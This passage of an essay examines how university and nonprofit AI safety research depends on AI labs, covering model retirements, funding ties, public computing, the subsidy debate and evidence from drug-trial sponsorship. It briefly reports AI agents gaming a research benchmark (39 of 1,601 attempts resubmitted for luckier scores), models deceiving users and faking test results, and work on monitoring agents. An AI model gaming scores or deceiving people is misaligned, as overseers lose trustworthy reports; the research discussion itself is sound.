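The companies announce retirements in advance, which gives researchers time to finish an experiment but doesn't help anyone who wants to check it later. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication study, describes running every experiment on one version of Claude before its retirement date. OpenAI set a retirement date of October 23, 2026 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first and third most-used models in the medical papers. Google set October 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore reopen an old model to researchers, but the promise doesn't commit it to doing so.

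Researchers can also lose access to tools. OpenAI will close its platform for running evaluations on November 30, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum. Models they have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base model. Safety researchers have used fine-tuning to test whether training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave more widely. They will soon need special permission from OpenAI to do this on its models.

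#### What survives

A professor might report that a model deceives its users, and the company might then retire the model. If another group tests the successor and finds no deception, the company may have fixed the problem or the original study may have been wrong, and nobody can run the old model to find out.

Published data can partly make up for losing access to a model. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested in 3,600 trials how profit-seeking instructions affect models' behavior. Rerunning it would cost about $123, but companies can retire their models and have already retired several of those tested, so exact reproduction has to rely on the published dataset. It includes the scores but not the models' raw answers or reasoning. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics but not whether the scoring was fair.

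Open-weight models free university researchers from depending on a company only if the researchers have enough computing power to run them. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Someone with enough GPUs could download the same weights and run the models again, but a researcher with only four GPUs could not do this for the largest one.

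Journals and conferences also add some pressure, because reviewers may expect a comparison with the best closed models. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-technology conferences, tells reviewers not to ask for one. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes this as the only known policy on closed models at a research venue.

### Gifts, fellowships and shared professors

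A company can support a professor's work with a gift or a research contract, and a contract may let the company review a paper before publication. The money doesn't fund the professor's job, but it may fund the student who does the experiments, who could lose that funding if the company doesn't renew it.

Fellowships fund individual students more directly. Through its 2023 Superalignment grants, OpenAI offered graduate students one-year fellowships worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The stipend was roughly twice what many American doctoral programs pay. A doctorate takes much longer than a year, so a student who builds a project around such a fellowship must find other money to finish it.

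Some professors work for a university and a company at once. Yann LeCun led Meta's AI research for years while remaining a professor at New York University. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto led a safety team at Anthropic and then returned to his university. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Universities gain knowledge of frontier systems from these professors, and companies gain expertise and some academic credibility. Because professors keep a secure job outside the company, they can quit over a disagreement more easily than full-time employees can. But their students and colleagues may find it awkward to criticize the company.

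Companies also hire academics outright. According to the 2023 paper in *Science*, industry's yearly hiring of AI faculty had grown eightfold since 2006, and almost 70% of new American AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. That trend may have since reversed. An outside summary of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 22% rise in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada between 2022 and 2024, with the additional graduates going into academia. But universities that train more researchers can still lose the few who know how to work with the largest models.

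Disclosure rules cover some of these ties. American researchers with federal health grants must report significant outside income and shares to their university, and the NSF requires most universities it funds to have a conflict-of-interest policy. This information goes to the university, which may itself want the company's money, and much less of it reaches the public. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors to declare their funding and competing interests in the paper, where readers can see them. American universities must tell the government about large foreign gifts, but no general federal rule requires the same for a gift from OpenAI or Anthropic. Disclosure alone does not show whether the money changes what researchers conclude.

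### What public computers can supply

Governments have begun to offer researchers computing power that no lab controls. The largest American effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), whose pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run a permanent version. An older NSF program quickly grants small amounts of computing time for first projects and reviews larger requests competitively, but its current award ends in 2027. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about 71% of users of these national machines and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

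California's version, CalCompute, is still a plan. A 2025 state law set up a group to design the public computing cluster and report by January 2027. Britain and the European Union already have machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the EU's JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. Scientists in other fields also use both, and the EU's program serves start-ups too.

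The value of these programs depends on the experiment:

| Safety experiment | What it needs | Can a public computer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question a released closed model 3,600 times | About $123 in model use | Not needed |
| Study the internals of an 8-billion-parameter open model | One GPU | Yes, and so can most departments |
| Study the internals of a 675-billion-parameter open model | At least 17 GPUs | Yes, if the application succeeds |
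| Train a model to rival the labs' best | Many thousands of GPUs for months | No |
| Test a lab's unreleased model | The lab's permission | No |

Public programs help most with large open models. Seventeen chips are beyond a typical academic group but would take up only about 0.3% of Isambard-AI. The wait for an allocation can be a problem when researchers want to warn people about a new model within weeks of its release.

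Researchers in poorer countries have fewer places to apply. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. They also found that Kenya's AI Safety Institute contributed to a joint international test of AI agents in 2025 by writing tasks and by translating and annotating test data in Kiswahili, but that there is no record of it running the models.

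Researchers can't run a closed model on publicly funded computers, because the lab keeps the weights. When the NAIRR pilot began in 2024, OpenAI offered the program up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and the social effects of AI. Researchers who received credits through this public program still had to use OpenAI's interface and follow its rules, and they had access only as long as OpenAI kept the model running.

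## Is outside alignment research a subsidy to the labs?

Safety groups and university researchers depend on the labs for models, but the labs benefit from them too. A lab can read a published alignment paper for free, use the method in its next model and hire the student who wrote it. Critics call this a subsidy from donors and taxpayers to some of the most valuable companies in the world.

A lab receives a subsidy when someone else pays for something it needs and the lab keeps the gain. A town that builds a road only one factory uses is subsidizing that factory. If everyone uses the road, the factory still benefits but shares the gain.

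The charge against outside research combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- The labs would otherwise have paid for the work. Displacement is the part of an outside grant that only replaces what a lab would have spent itself.
- The results make the labs' products easier to sell.
- Outside programs train the people the labs hire.

### Would the labs have paid anyway?

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors often pay for work the labs would have done anyway. A company spends on safety until further spending would no longer pay off commercially. If a charity does some of the same work, the company can spend less and end up equally safe. Donors therefore achieve little by funding work that a lab might produce within a couple of months. The post adds that the attack on Hugging Face gave labs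 stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, so they would now do more of this work on their own.

The post also argues that visible accidents push companies and governments to do more about safety, so outside work that prevents a minor accident may remove the pressure that would have led them to do the same work. It concludes that this work could be useless or even slightly harmful until AI systems are able to take over the world, when preventing accidents becomes essential. This is a risky basis for decisions, because the author admits not knowing when that will happen, and accidents can hurt people outside the labs.

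The thermostat comparison leaves out how much usefulness a developer must give up for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount and picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. If outsiders reduce the usefulness lost to a measure, such a developer may adopt it even if it had rejected it before. Redwood cautions that developers don't always choose this way.

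Nobody seems to have measured how much outside alignment research displaces the labs' own spending. That would require knowing what a lab would have spent without the outside work, which even its managers may not know. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* tried to answer the simpler question in its title, but warned that its measure had a dubious connection to the quantity of interest.

### A $10 million grant

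Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a university group for alignment research, some of which Lab A would otherwise have done itself. At a displacement rate of 40%, Lab A cuts its own safety spending by $4 million, so total safety spending rises by $6 million.

The grant's value then depends on what Lab A does with the $4 million. If it moves the money to another safety project, total safety spending rises by the full $10 million. If it pays the money to shareholders, the foundation has wasted 40% of its grant but done no harm. If it spends the money on making its models more capable, the foundation has helped increase the risk it wanted to reduce.

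To compare the good and the harm, let *h* be the number of dollars of safety work it takes to undo the harm of one dollar of capabilities work. If *G* is the grant, *d* is the displacement rate and all the freed money goes to capabilities, then

net benefit = G(1 − d) − hdG

and the grant does net harm when *d* is greater than 1/(1 + h). For a $10 million grant, in millions of dollars:

| Displacement rate | Money freed | Added safety work | Net benefit if *h* = 0.1 | Net benefit if *h* = 1 | Net benefit if *h* = 2 |
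|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 7.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 5.6 | 2 | −2 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 3.4 | −2 | −8 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 1.2 | −6 | −14 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −20 |
| Break-even rate | | | 91% | 50% | 33% |

A low value of *h* seems more plausible because companies already spend so much on capabilities that another $4 million changes little, while safety research is a small enough field for $6 million to matter. Someone who thinks each day of delay is very valuable would choose a higher value. The calculation also assumes that a dollar buys as much safety at a university as at a lab.

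The displacement rate can be negative. If the university group finds a flaw that Lab A has to fix, Lab A may spend $2 million more on safety than it had planned, so the $10 million grant leads to $12 million of safety work. The rate can also exceed 100% when the group publishes its results. If four labs would each have spent $3 million on the same problem, a $10 million grant that solves it saves them $12 million in total. Much of their work would have been duplicated, so less safety research is lost than that figure suggests.

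The money a grant frees up for a lab may matter less than the grant's effect on sales. At a 40% rate and *h* = 0.1, the grant's net benefit is $5.6 million. If the results also improved Lab A's product enough that investors put another $56 million into capabilities, the harm would cancel that benefit. One alignment method may have attracted far more investment than that.

### Training models on human feedback

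In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, the product that made the company famous in late 2022.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. OpenAI had no for-profit arm until 2019, so donors helped pay for early RLHF work that later went into a commercial product. This comes close to a subsidy, although the research took place inside a lab.

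Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted to reach harder problems, such as training AI systems whose work people can't easily judge, and thought the field had to build the basic method first. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked.

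He rejected the charge that RLHF had greatly sped up AI. He argued that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would increasingly have developed RLHF themselves. In a footnote he guessed that his work at OpenAI had accelerated AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

A commenter replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, and that this was mostly due to RLHF. The answer was that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI had trained one earlier model on examples and its successor with RLHF, and the difference between them was real but modest. The commenter then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved erratically, as a model built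 without RLHF, but that claim about its training was an outsider's guess.

The two sides were closer on the size of the effect. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. The other side thought such an increase could bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. The critic still considered the $10 billion three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward general AI.

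Another commenter noticed a problem with the defense that others would have developed RLHF anyway. If so, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. The reply was that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, which is true, but it matters for the harm as well as the good. A donor who excuses a grant's commercial effects because the work would have happened anyway has to discount its safety benefits for the same reason.

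### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything that doesn't already improve with general progress in AI. They ran 26 chat models through standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and common sense. To give each model a single capability score, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that varies most across models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation in the results.

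They ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer, and compared the capability ranking with each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
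| Recognizing everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench tracked ability about as closely as another ability test would. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem, which means a lab can raise its scores on them just by training a larger model, and a donor who pays to raise them is funding gains that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and warned that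 researchers have a reason to do it in grant applications.

The study is dated, since it covered models from 2024 and earlier. It compared different models, so it can't show how a particular safety method affects a single model. A low correlation with capability also doesn't mean that labs will neglect a problem. For example, more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, but labs have strong reasons to fix this, as Anthropic's bug bounty suggests.

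### Who will use the results?

Whether any kind of alignment research is good for the world depends on who uses it. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also works for someone who wants help building a dangerous model. Tools for looking inside models can help engineers make them more powerful. Besides the technology itself, a funder therefore has to consider who will receive the result, what they stand to gain from it, and whether anything limits what they do with it.

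In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, David Krueger described a "ditch of danger", in which progress in alignment could make the world less safe for a while. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better one is worth a lot of money before anyone can fully trust it, and the company that deploys it collects the profit while everyone shares the risk.

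*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that without regulation, only cautious labs adopt additional safety checks, which slows them down and lets reckless labs take the lead. The author thinks the weakest premise may be that caution slows a lab down. This argument applies to checks that take time and money, which a reckless lab would skip if they might delay a release. Krueger's applies to methods that improve a product, such as RLHF, which a reckless lab would gladly use.

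### Six kinds of research

The table gives a rough judgment of how well the subsidy charge fits each kind of research in late 2026.

| Research | Would labs do it anyway? | Does it help them sell? | Is it a subsidy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Yes | Yes, a great deal | Mostly |
| Monitoring | Increasingly | Yes, especially for AI agents | Mostly |
| Evaluations | The tests, but not the outside judgment | If the results reassure customers | Partly |
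| Interpretability | Partly | A little so far | Partly |
| Theory | Rarely | No | Hardly |
| Work critical of labs | No | No, though it can help a rival | Hardly |

Monitoring has become commercially important because companies want to sell agents that act on their own. A commenter in *ceselder's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, called alignment probably the biggest obstacle to selling such agents, since customers don't want a product that leaks personal information or fakes its test results. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI got work that a security firm would have charged for, and METR's donors paid for METR's share. Refusing lab money protects METR's independence but makes such work a subsidy to the labs.

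Evaluations are different because a lab can't supply an outsider's judgment, even if it runs its own tests. The public benefits from an honest verdict, and so does the lab if the verdict is favorable. The argument that this work is a subsidy is weakest when the evaluator can publish a bad result, because a result that delays a release could cost the lab far more than it saved on testing.

*Safetywashing* left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks in 2024. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that funding interpretability, or work to stop models from scheming, was unlikely to make AI more profitable. This seems broadly right, but labs do see some value in interpretability, since OpenAI brought in Goodfire mainly to help its own researchers.

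Theoretical alignment research includes problems such as how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check its answer. *When is AI safety research harmful?* argues that highly theoretical research probably wouldn't happen otherwise, while empirical safety research is more likely to happen anyway. But theoretical research that wouldn't otherwise happen is still useful only if someone applies it.

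Work critical of labs is the hardest to call a subsidy. No lab would have paid METR to announce that Anthropic's risk report did not support its conclusion. But Anthropic got a free review of its reasoning, which it could use to write a better report.

Donors who pay for training programs probably displace little lab spending, because a lab has little reason to teach general skills that a worker can take to a rival. Some trainees join labs, which then get researchers whom others paid to train. But the researchers keep part of the value of that training as salary, and labs contribute some of the mentors.

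### Replies to the charge

Defenders of outside research argue that labs spend too little on safety, and on a narrow range of questions. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), corporate research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and neglects their effects on users and society. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed the safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A forum post on the study, *IAPS*, names three approaches that may progress slowly without outside help:

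- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behavior;
- multi-agent safety, which concerns how AI systems behave together;
- safety by design, which means building systems to be safe from the start.

This is a good reason to fund these subjects, but a list like this can go out of date quickly. Since the attack on Hugging Face, for example, labs have had an obvious commercial reason to study how agents behave together.

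*The case for independent AI safety funding*, a fund's appeal to donors, argues that researchers outside the labs can dissent more easily and are better suited to exploring new methods. It also says that labs later adopted some of these methods, which supports both sides, since the work was different enough that the labs had not done it, but they then got it for free. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) sensibly suggest that governments and others acting in the public interest should specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse, because alignment work also has commercial value.

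Another reply is that published work serves everyone. A university can use a published method on an open-weight model, and a regulator can read about it. But a lab with thousands of chips and millions of customers can do much more with the same paper. Labs also share work with outsiders. Anthropic, for instance, released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models.

Some critics say alignment research also gives the labs an excuse to race. A commenter on *AI safety needs startups* doubted this and thought money, appeals to national security and a general bias toward building did more to justify the race. That seems right, since labs with very different safety programs are all competing hard.

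### When AI systems do the research

The case for outside funding changes if a lab can produce alignment research cheaply with its own models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Chen worked in Anthropic's fellowship program and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

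For each of ten problems, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open-weight model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the results on several safety benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. One benchmark was hidden from the agents, and their top method for every problem also improved the score on that benchmark.

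Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with safety research experience for ideas, and gave each up to eight hours. They received ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, against $150 for a human, so the comparison on one problem looks roughly like this:

- five agents × 6.4 hours × $4 = $128, not counting the GPUs;
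- one human × 8 hours × $150 = $1,200.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and they may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. The more telling result is that 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

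In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

If these results hold up, donors have less reason to fund new fixes for problems that already have good benchmarks. Suppose an agent hour at $4 could replace a human hour at $150. A lab could then do the work of a $10 million grant for about $267,000. The grant would free very little of the lab's money, but it would add almost no safety, so it would be more a waste than a subsidy. The earlier formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of safety everywhere.

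Public benchmarks would become more valuable. Researchers, including some at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, built public tests such as HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests. A lab's AI agents can now use a set of these tests to find a training method within hours. Chen and colleagues found that the results of optimizing for a single benchmark didn't generalize, so the agents need a variety of tests. Donors who pay for public benchmarks may therefore be giving labs a larger subsidy than before, though the donors also get safer models.

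Outside researchers would add most where answers are hard to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-produced alignment research could look convincing while containing errors that neither humans nor agents notice, and that the developer would then wrongly believe its next model was safe. Even on well-measured problems, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. An outside group that looks for such errors does work that a lab in a hurry might skip.

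Outside groups would still have to buy the best research agents from the labs, so a growing part of each grant could return to the labs as revenue, whatever the group studied.

### Getting something back

Several remedies could recover some of what the labs gain, and each has costs.

In the example with 40% displacement, a foundation could make its $10 million grant only if Lab A put the $4 million it expected to save into other safety research. Total safety spending would then rise by $10 million instead of $6 million. But nobody knows the true displacement rate, and Lab A could offer money it had already planned to spend. If Lab A paid the same research group, that would also create a financial tie that groups like METR refuse. Lab A could instead pay into a fund whose grants it doesn't choose, such as the Alignment Project run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

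A government could fund outside research with a levy on the labs, so that no lab could leave the funding to donors or rivals. A charge of 0.1% on a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million a year. The lab might respond by cutting its own safety budget, on the grounds that it had already paid its share. If it cut $8 million, total safety spending would still rise by $12 million, and the lab would pay for the increase. The harder part would be passing the law and keeping the companies from influencing how the government spends the money.

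Researchers could also ask labs for model access in exchange for results. They can't stop a lab from using a published idea, but they can set license terms for their code, datasets and test questions. A license could make a benchmark free for academic use and require frontier labs that use it to give qualified researchers access to the models they test. Epoch AI already charges for the programs that check answers to its newest mathematics benchmark, so there is some precedent for treating labs as customers.

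Access costs a lab much less than a levy would, and researchers often can't buy it. But researchers would become more dependent on the lab if it could choose who qualified or withdraw access after an unwelcome finding. A lab could also refuse the license and write its own tests, so a single group would have little bargaining power. The terms would be more useful if the large funders required them of every group that builds benchmarks with their money.

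## Is there evidence that dependence changes what researchers study and conclude?

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether depending on a lab makes outside safety researchers less free to reach conclusions the lab dislikes. The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where reviewers have compared thousands of trials. Studies of AI research mostly count topics and citations, so they provide little evidence about conclusions.

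Dependence could affect research in three ways, and each would need different evidence:

| Effect | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered findings | An evaluator reruns a test until Lab A's model passes, then reports only that run | Evaluators with and without ties to Lab A get different results from the same test |
| Altered topics | A group drops its tests for deception and studies something Lab A finds useful | Similar groups with and without ties choose different questions |
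| Softened language | A summary calls a serious failure "an area for improvement" | Readers who don't know who wrote the summary find it milder than the results it describes |

Dependence can have one of these effects on a group without the others. If Millrace, the invented nonprofit, stopped testing for deception but reported all its results accurately, checking its reports for errors would not reveal the change.

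### What drug trials show

In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published the main study of sponsorship, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, and has not replaced it. The study covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021).

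The reviewers used risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| What the reviewers compared | Papers | Sponsored studies against others | Range of uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favored the product's effectiveness | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favored the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
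| Results on harms favored the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored trials did. The ratio for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion. The last row shows how often studies' written conclusions matched their results. If they matched in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones.

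The sponsored trials were as good as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them afterwards, and better at hiding who received which treatment. A reviewer who checked only these usual standards would have missed the difference in results.

The reviewers could not estimate how much sponsored trials exaggerate a drug's benefits, because the 19 papers with that information reported it in ways that could not be combined. The review also can't distinguish between possible causes of the exaggeration. The reviewers listed ways a sponsor might influence a study, from framing the question to putting "spin" on the conclusions (reported in Medical Xpress, 2017). Another possible cause is that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. Sismondo argues that industry funding must bias the outcomes, since other funders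 have no consistent reason to favor one result. That conclusion is premature, because independent trials may test different drugs or test them at a different stage.

A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, suggests that the degree of company involvement matters. Among its 409 trials with industry funding, results favored the sponsor in 279 of the 303 that only industry funded (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). Favorable results were therefore 15% more common in the trials that only industry funded. The odds ratio is much larger, at 2.9, because it compares odds of about 12 to 1 with odds of about 4 to 1.

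### How far medicine resembles AI safety

Sismondo points out that sponsorship in medicine usually means control, which limits the comparison with AI safety. Companies spend 70–75% of their trial budgets on contract research organizations, firms that run trials for hire. Company statisticians often analyze the data, and ghostwriters draft the papers. Cochrane's ratios therefore mostly measure what happens when a company runs the research, and they are a poor guide to a nonprofit that writes its own reports and takes free API credits. Irregular, which labs pay to run their security tests, is a closer match to the medical case.

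AI safety also lacks a clear equivalent of a favorable result. A drug company wants its drug to beat the alternative, but a lab can gain from an alarming finding that makes its model look powerful. Anyone counting favorable reports would have to judge whether each finding helps or hurts the lab, and reasonable people could disagree.

The problem of missing comparisons carries over from drug research to AI safety. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors couldn't tell from such trials whether a rival's drug was better. METR's report on four labs left out comparisons between them for a different reason, to preserve its relationships, but readers likewise couldn't tell which company was safest.

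Unpublished work is also a problem in both fields. Among the antidepressant trials that companies submitted to American and Swedish regulators, those with positive results were much more likely to reach medical journals, so the drugs looked more effective than they were. The silent exit that METR offered those four labs could hide unfavorable assessments in a similar way.

### What studies of AI research have measured

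*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using their acknowledgments to identify who funded the work. The share acknowledging company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages appear to be each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations. That calculation favors small groups, because an h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, and the company-funded group was by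 far the smallest. The medians are a better guide. Even the medians don't show that company funding increased a paper's influence, since companies may fund stronger researchers, or tools that everyone has to cite.

The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weak. Company-funded papers cited each other about two percentage points more than average, but papers in the other two groups cited their own group at rates even further above average. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, averaging 4.8 years old compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers.

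Gnewuch and colleagues did not examine what the papers concluded. Their study also focused on funding that authors acknowledged, so it would miss many of the ties that matter most to safety groups, such as early access to a model.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* looks more directly at which topics researchers study. The researchers collected generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to identify the papers on safety and reliability, 383 with company authors and 795 with university authors. A separate keyword search of titles and abstracts found that 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered risks that arise once people use AI products.

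The gap looks different topic by topic. Dividing the counts by each side's total output gives the number of papers per 1,000 on generative AI:

| Topic | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Model disclosures and audits | 4 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

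Companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors twice as often as universities did. Paying customers notice these failures, so the pattern fits commercial interest better than general neglect. Companies and universities wrote equally often about persuasion and addiction, which are also awkward subjects for a company. Most of the company figures rest on fewer than ten papers, so a few more papers could change them. Overall, 16% of company papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers.

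These numbers compare labs with universities, but measuring the effect of dependence requires comparing universities and nonprofits that have lab ties with those that don't. They also cover only published work, and a lab may study how its products persuade people without publishing the results.

Social media researchers also need data that companies control. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the published papers it examined had ties to industry. If those ties had no influence on topics, about half the papers on each topic should have them. The share was close to that for mental health and political behavior, higher for research on how people share misinformation, and much lower for research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which seems more likely to reveal harm caused by the companies.

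The figures can't show that industry ties changed what anyone chose to study. Companies may have supported people who were already studying users, or shared the kind of data that suits that work. Either way, the public would learn more about users' mistakes than about the platforms' design. In a similar example from medicine, 40% of the food industry-sponsored projects in one study concerned physical inactivity and 10% concerned highly processed food. Judging the effect of sponsorship would also require the proportions among projects the industry didn't sponsor.

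### Critics with lab ties, and critics without

Several groups with lab ties have published findings or criticism unfavorable to the labs. METR said that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 a far lower score than the company had claimed, on a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. Redwood Research has criticized companies it works with.

These cases show that dependence doesn't always silence a group, but they don't show how often it does. Measuring that would require knowing how many unwelcome findings each group could have published. METR has also acknowledged that its relationship with OpenAI affected judgment calls in its report on the Hugging Face attack, so dependence can soften a report that is still critical.

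METR made three of its 22 listed assessments without the developers' help, which allows a limited comparison. Someone could remove the names from all 22 and ask readers to rate how severe the language is relative to the evidence. Milder language in the partnership reports would suggest that cooperation softens the wording. But with only three reports made without help, and models that differ in ability, only a large difference would be informative.

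Groups that work without lab money or access are harder to compare with those that rely on labs, because they often ask different questions. The AI Now Institute focuses on the power of large technology companies, while METR measures what models can do and how well labs control them. Both could be right about their own subject. If AI Now's conclusions are harsher, that could reflect its independence, its choice of subject or the views its staff held before they joined.

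*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* calls the dangers of autonomous AI speculative and says that concern about them has drawn attention away from present harms. METR and Redwood exist largely because their founders took those dangers seriously. The paper's researchers were funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, none of which is a lab. The disagreement is about what matters, and knowing who funded each side won't settle it.

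### Can a field narrow without anyone intending it?

In early 2026 a writer in the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use their money and careers to do the most good, described how this could happen. The movement named AI safety as a top cause, and some of its supporters joined AI companies. Anthropic's success made many of them rich. They will give through funds and advisers that the movement built, and some of the money will go to groups that assess Anthropic.

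On this account, Anthropic's staff share colleagues, sources of information and an interest in the company's success, so enough of them will prefer the same kinds of groups. Evaluators whose work fits Anthropic's continued existence will grow, while groups that want the company to stop will struggle. Unlike Bass's allegation, this argument doesn't depend on METR being on anyone's payroll.

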